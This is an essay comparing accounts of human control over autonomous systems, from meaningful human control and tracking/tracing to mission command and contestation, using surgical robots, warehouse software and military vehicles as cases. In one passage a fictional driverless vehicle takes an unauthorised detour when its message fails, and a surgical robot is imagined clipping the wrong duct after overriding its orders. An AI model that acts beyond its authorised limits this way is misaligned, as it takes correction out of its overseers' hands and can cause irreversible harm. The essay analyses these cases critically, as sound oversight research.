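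Many writers would also leave irreversible decisions to people. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, divide authority by risk. Their AI system decides alone in routine tasks such as data entry, and proposes decisions under human supervision in moderately risky ones. In high-risk tasks, including the control of surgical robots, it only supports a person who makes the final decision. They require that this person's choice affect the outcome, so a system that let a doctor object but proceeded regardless would not qualify.

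Irreversible harm is a reason to want the most accurate decision, whether a person or a robot makes it. If surgeons clip the wrong duct more often than the robot does, reserving that decision for them causes more irreversible injuries. Reserving high-risk decisions for people would also be a mistake in the warehouse. A robot arm that fails to slow down can kill a worker, and a sensor can react to a person much faster than a supervisor can.

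### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on weapon systems in the UK, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks. Many governments and scholars liked the idea but disagreed about what it required. Some critics of these weapons held that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others thought that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper procedures when planning where to use a weapon.

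In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to explain what makes control meaningful. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since her whole task may be to press a button when a light comes on. They also argue that a person does not always have to approve each act at the time. They adapt the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, according to which a person controls an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for cases where a machine is part of that process, which they call tracking and tracing.

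Tracking means that a system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people involved, and to the facts those reasons depend on. The test is whether it would act differently if those reasons or facts changed. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies failed this test. It had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

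A surgical robot could fail in the same way. If the duct lay to the left of the artery in all its training videos, the robot might learn to clip whatever was on the left. A surgeon clips the duct because it leads to the gallbladder. The robot would succeed on every ordinary patient without using that reason, so its maker has to test it on unusual anatomy, however many ordinary operations it has done successfully.

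Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case that fails this condition, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A surgical robot could fail the condition in the same way, even if everyone means well. Its engineers might know that it does badly on inflamed gallbladders and expect surgeons to take care, while the surgeon accepts responsibility but believes the robot works on everyone.

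The condition also applies before the operation begins. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system takes over in split-second emergencies, when it is too late for the pilot to learn how it works. He has to check before the flight that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do, and its designers have to make that check possible. Likewise, a surgeon could be responsible for starting an operation without finding out whether she can stop a clip in time. If the maker gave her no way to find out, the maker would be responsible.

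Under this account, machines that act faster than people can be acceptable. A robot arm that slows down near a worker can meet both conditions if it reliably detects people and an engineer who understands its limits is responsible for it. Designers can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists, and a fence around a picking arm works the same way.

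### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons but do not specify whose, and they accept that a system under meaningful human control may serve bad ends. In one of their examples, a commander carries out an unlawful attack by deliberately using a weapon that cannot follow the laws of war. They count this as meaningful human control because the weapon does what she wants and she is clearly to blame.

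By that standard, software that sends shelves to pickers as fast as the manager wishes could be under meaningful human control even while the pickers' wrists get worse. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports a stricter view, on which the system must respond to reasons that really count, not just to whatever motivates the person in charge. The warehouse software would fail this stricter test if it ignored the pickers' health. This view seems closer to what people want from the concept, but somebody must decide how much the pickers' health counts before anyone can say whether the software is under control.

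A system can also follow a person's immediate reasons while failing her more distant ones. If a surgeon points at the main bile duct by mistake and the robot clips it, the robot has done exactly what she asked but defeated her purpose in asking. A warning might have prevented the injury.

### Attempts to measure it

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. One is that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. A hospital could check this by listing whom its rules hold responsible for each step and asking whether that person can change what happens. The rules would fail the check if they held a surgeon responsible for a clip that closes before she can react.

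Suryana and colleagues (2025) applied the conditions to interviews with 103 Tesla users. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the study identified particular failures, such as gaps between what drivers expected and what the car did, but did not produce a score for whether a car complies. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) examines how closely drivers' questionnaire answers agree with measurements of their behaviour. Either method could mislead by itself, because a driver may feel in control and still brake too late.

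The same methods could work in an operating theatre, where researchers could time how quickly a surgeon stops a misplaced clip and ask how much control she felt she had. They would work less well for the pick rate, because a manager might feel fully in control of the shelf-delivery software and adjust it within seconds, yet researchers still wouldn't know whether the software responded to the pickers' reasons. Liu and Xu also note that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition, so a regulator would have trouble setting a pass mark.

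### Handing over, commanding and contesting

Authority can shift between the surgeon and the robot during an operation. Wu and colleagues want a robot to slow down, stop or return control when its confidence falls, its sensors conflict, the patient shows discomfort or the task goes beyond its agreed limits. The surgeon can then leave routine work to the robot and concentrate on the exceptions. But handovers tend to come at difficult moments, and a robot that mistakes one duct for another with high confidence will not return control.

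Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing "control" with "command" in military robotics. They argue that requiring a person to oversee and intervene in a robot's actions wastes the robot's speed and doesn't work when communications fail. Under the military practice of mission command, a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and a subordinate works out how to carry out the order. Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, modelled her version on advance care directives, in which patients record in advance how they want doctors to treat them.

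Surgeons could use this approach for decisions that must be quick during the operation but that they can think through calmly beforehand, such as what the robot should do if it loses sight of the duct.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional story that also shows its main danger. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle and tells it to consult him about any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't reach the commander, so it takes the detour without consulting him, and he approves afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success because the vehicle served his wider purpose.

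In an operation, the same reasoning could be disastrous. A robot that gets no answer from the surgeon might conclude that her wider purpose is to save the patient, then place a clip where blood hides the anatomy and close the main bile duct. Her approval afterwards would not undo the injury. Yet a robot that never departs from its orders could hold still while the patient bleeds from a visible artery. The surgeon could deal with both dangers by stating in advance which limits the robot may override. She might allow it to press on a bleeding vessel without asking, since it can stop pressing, but never to clip or cut without her permission.

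People who do not give the orders can have a right to contest them. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) studies teams of people and drones in disaster response, and argues that people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what a system does. A warehouse picker cannot override her expected rate, but she could challenge it if she knew how managers had set it and could take her objection to someone who could change it. She would also need protection from discipline while she waited for an answer. Contesting a decision takes time, so it works much better for a rate that will apply for months than for a surgical clip that is about to close.

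### When oversight makes a bad system look safe

Longo warns that organisations can reduce a principle such as human control to logs and on-screen prompts that demonstrate it only on paper. The operator remains formally responsible but loses any practical chance to object. Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), goes further, arguing that requiring oversight can legitimise systems that nobody can oversee. A hospital might refuse to buy a robot that sometimes clips the wrong duct, but accept the same robot once it is told that a surgeon will supervise every step. If the surgeon cannot catch the error, her supervision has made patients less safe, because the hospital would have refused the robot without it.

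Experiments on automation bias give this criticism a good deal of support. Supervision may still be worthwhile, since a surgeon who catches some errors may be better than no surgeon at all. But defenders of oversight have to name the errors that supervisors are supposed to catch. They also have to show that, under realistic conditions, supervisors catch enough of these errors in time and cause less harm by overruling the robot when it is right than they prevent. If they can't show this, they have to justify using the robot as if it were unsupervised.

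When a decision belongs to someone for reasons other than accuracy, leaving it with that person has to be defended on those other grounds. A patient's consent to surgery, for example, should be judged by whether she understood the choice and could have refused. Her error rate is irrelevant because the purpose of her consent is not to catch the surgeon's mistakes.

### Four decisions compared

| Decision | Better performer decides | Some decisions reserved for people | Meaningful human control | Shifting authority, command or contestation |
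|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the hourly pick rate | Software, once people have weighed output against injuries | People, because the decision weighs values | Software may set it if it responds to pickers' reasons and someone answers for it | Managers set it and pickers can contest it |
| Slowing near a person | The robot | The robot, within a risk limit that people choose | The robot, if it detects people reliably and an engineer answers for it | The robot; a worker may stop it but not order it to go faster |
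| Choosing where to clip a duct | Whoever injures fewer patients | The surgeon, because nobody can undo a cut | Either, if the choice tracks the anatomy and someone understands the robot's limits | The robot, until it becomes uncertain or the surgeon steps in |
| Departing from the plan when bleeding starts | Probably the surgeon at present | The surgeon, within the patient's consent | The surgeon, unless tests show that the robot responds to her priorities | The robot takes the holding action she chose in advance, then she takes over |

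The dispute over the pick rate is about whether there is a correct rate that software could find. There is one only after somebody has decided how much injury is acceptable for a given output. That judgment is the most important part of the decision, and people have to make it under every approach. Pickers have a strong claim to share in it with managers, because they bear the injuries.

Under all four answers, the robot may slow itself down near a person. The remaining dispute is over how close a person can get before it should slow, and how many needless stops are worth one avoided injury. These are also decisions about values, but people can make them months before anyone approaches the arm.

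Views differ most on whether a surgical robot should choose where to place a clip. People who would give each decision to whoever performs better would let the robot choose once good evidence showed that it injured fewer patients than surgeons did, but those who reserve irreversible decisions for people would still refuse. Under meaningful human control, the robot could choose if its maker had tested it on unusual anatomy and the surgeon knew the results. Authority could also shift between the robot and the surgeon depending on how uncertain the robot is, but this works only if the robot's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors.

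There is less disagreement about bleeding once the decision is divided into parts. The robot can hold the instruments still under orders, because this has to happen at once. The surgeon should choose how to close the artery while robots have little experience of real bleeding. Switching to open surgery means a larger wound and a longer recovery, so the surgeon should discuss it with the patient beforehand and then decide on her behalf.

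### Whether surgeons should remain the chief decision-makers

In the journal announcement *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery*, Prokar Dasgupta says that "human surgeons must continue to be the chief decision-makers". He is the lead author of *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (*Frontiers in Science*, May 2026). The article forecasts that AI systems will be better than surgeons at predicting what will happen during an operation, but it gives three reasons why hospitals are still unlikely to rely on AI alone: liability for errors would be unclear, AI trained on past data will perform poorly in emergencies and unusual cases, and surgeons generally understand the situation in the room best.

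Unclear liability is a reason to clarify the law, and it would be odd to accept more injured patients just to make liability clearer. Today's robots have difficulty with unusual cases, which is a much better reason to leave those cases to the surgeon, but it gives little reason to leave her the routine ones. The surgeon may also lose some of her better understanding if the robot does the dissection. Congdon's *AI in the OR* reports further concerns about maintaining skills and protecting professional autonomy. Skills matter to patients because someone has to take over when the robot fails, but a surgeon's professional autonomy is a poor reason to expose patients to extra risk.

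The article proposes that the AI system offer several options for the next step, each with its probability of a good outcome, and that the surgeon choose or modify one and carry it out. It would show this information only to the main decision-makers, to keep the chain of command clear. But it also warns that a surgeon who sees herself as the sole decision-maker can cause catastrophes by failing to address her colleagues' concerns. A nurse who isn't shown the software's uncertainty about the duct cannot raise it. The surgeon can keep the authority to give orders while everyone in the room sees the warnings.

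Suppose a robot became better than surgeons at choosing where to clip, making 1 wrong choice per 1,000 operations to their 3. In 100,000 operations, surgeons working alone would choose wrongly 300 times and the robot 100 times. If a surgeon reviewed every robot choice, accepting and rejecting suggestions at the rates Morais and colleagues found with still frames, she would let through about 61 of the robot's 100 errors. She would also reject about 23,000 correct choices and, at her usual error rate, replace about 69 of them with wrong ones. The total would be about 130 errors, fewer than surgeons would make alone but more than the robot would. The same pattern appears in research on people working with AI.

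The result depends heavily on how often she overrules the robot. If she still caught 39% of its errors but rejected fewer than about 13% of its correct choices, her review would bring the total below 100. Both rates might change if surgeons knew the robot was reliable, so a hospital would have to compare the robot's results with and without review. It would need a separate comparison for inflamed gallbladders, where the robot's advantage might disappear.

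If a surgeon's review of the robot's clip placements added errors, she should stop approving each clip. She would still decide with the patient whether to operate and whether to use the robot, judge whether the patient's gallbladder resembled those the robot was tested on, and stop the robot if she saw something it had not been built to handle. In that sense she could be the chief decision-maker without making every decision. Patients could still reasonably ask for a surgeon to choose the clip's position, as long as someone told them that the robot made fewer mistakes.
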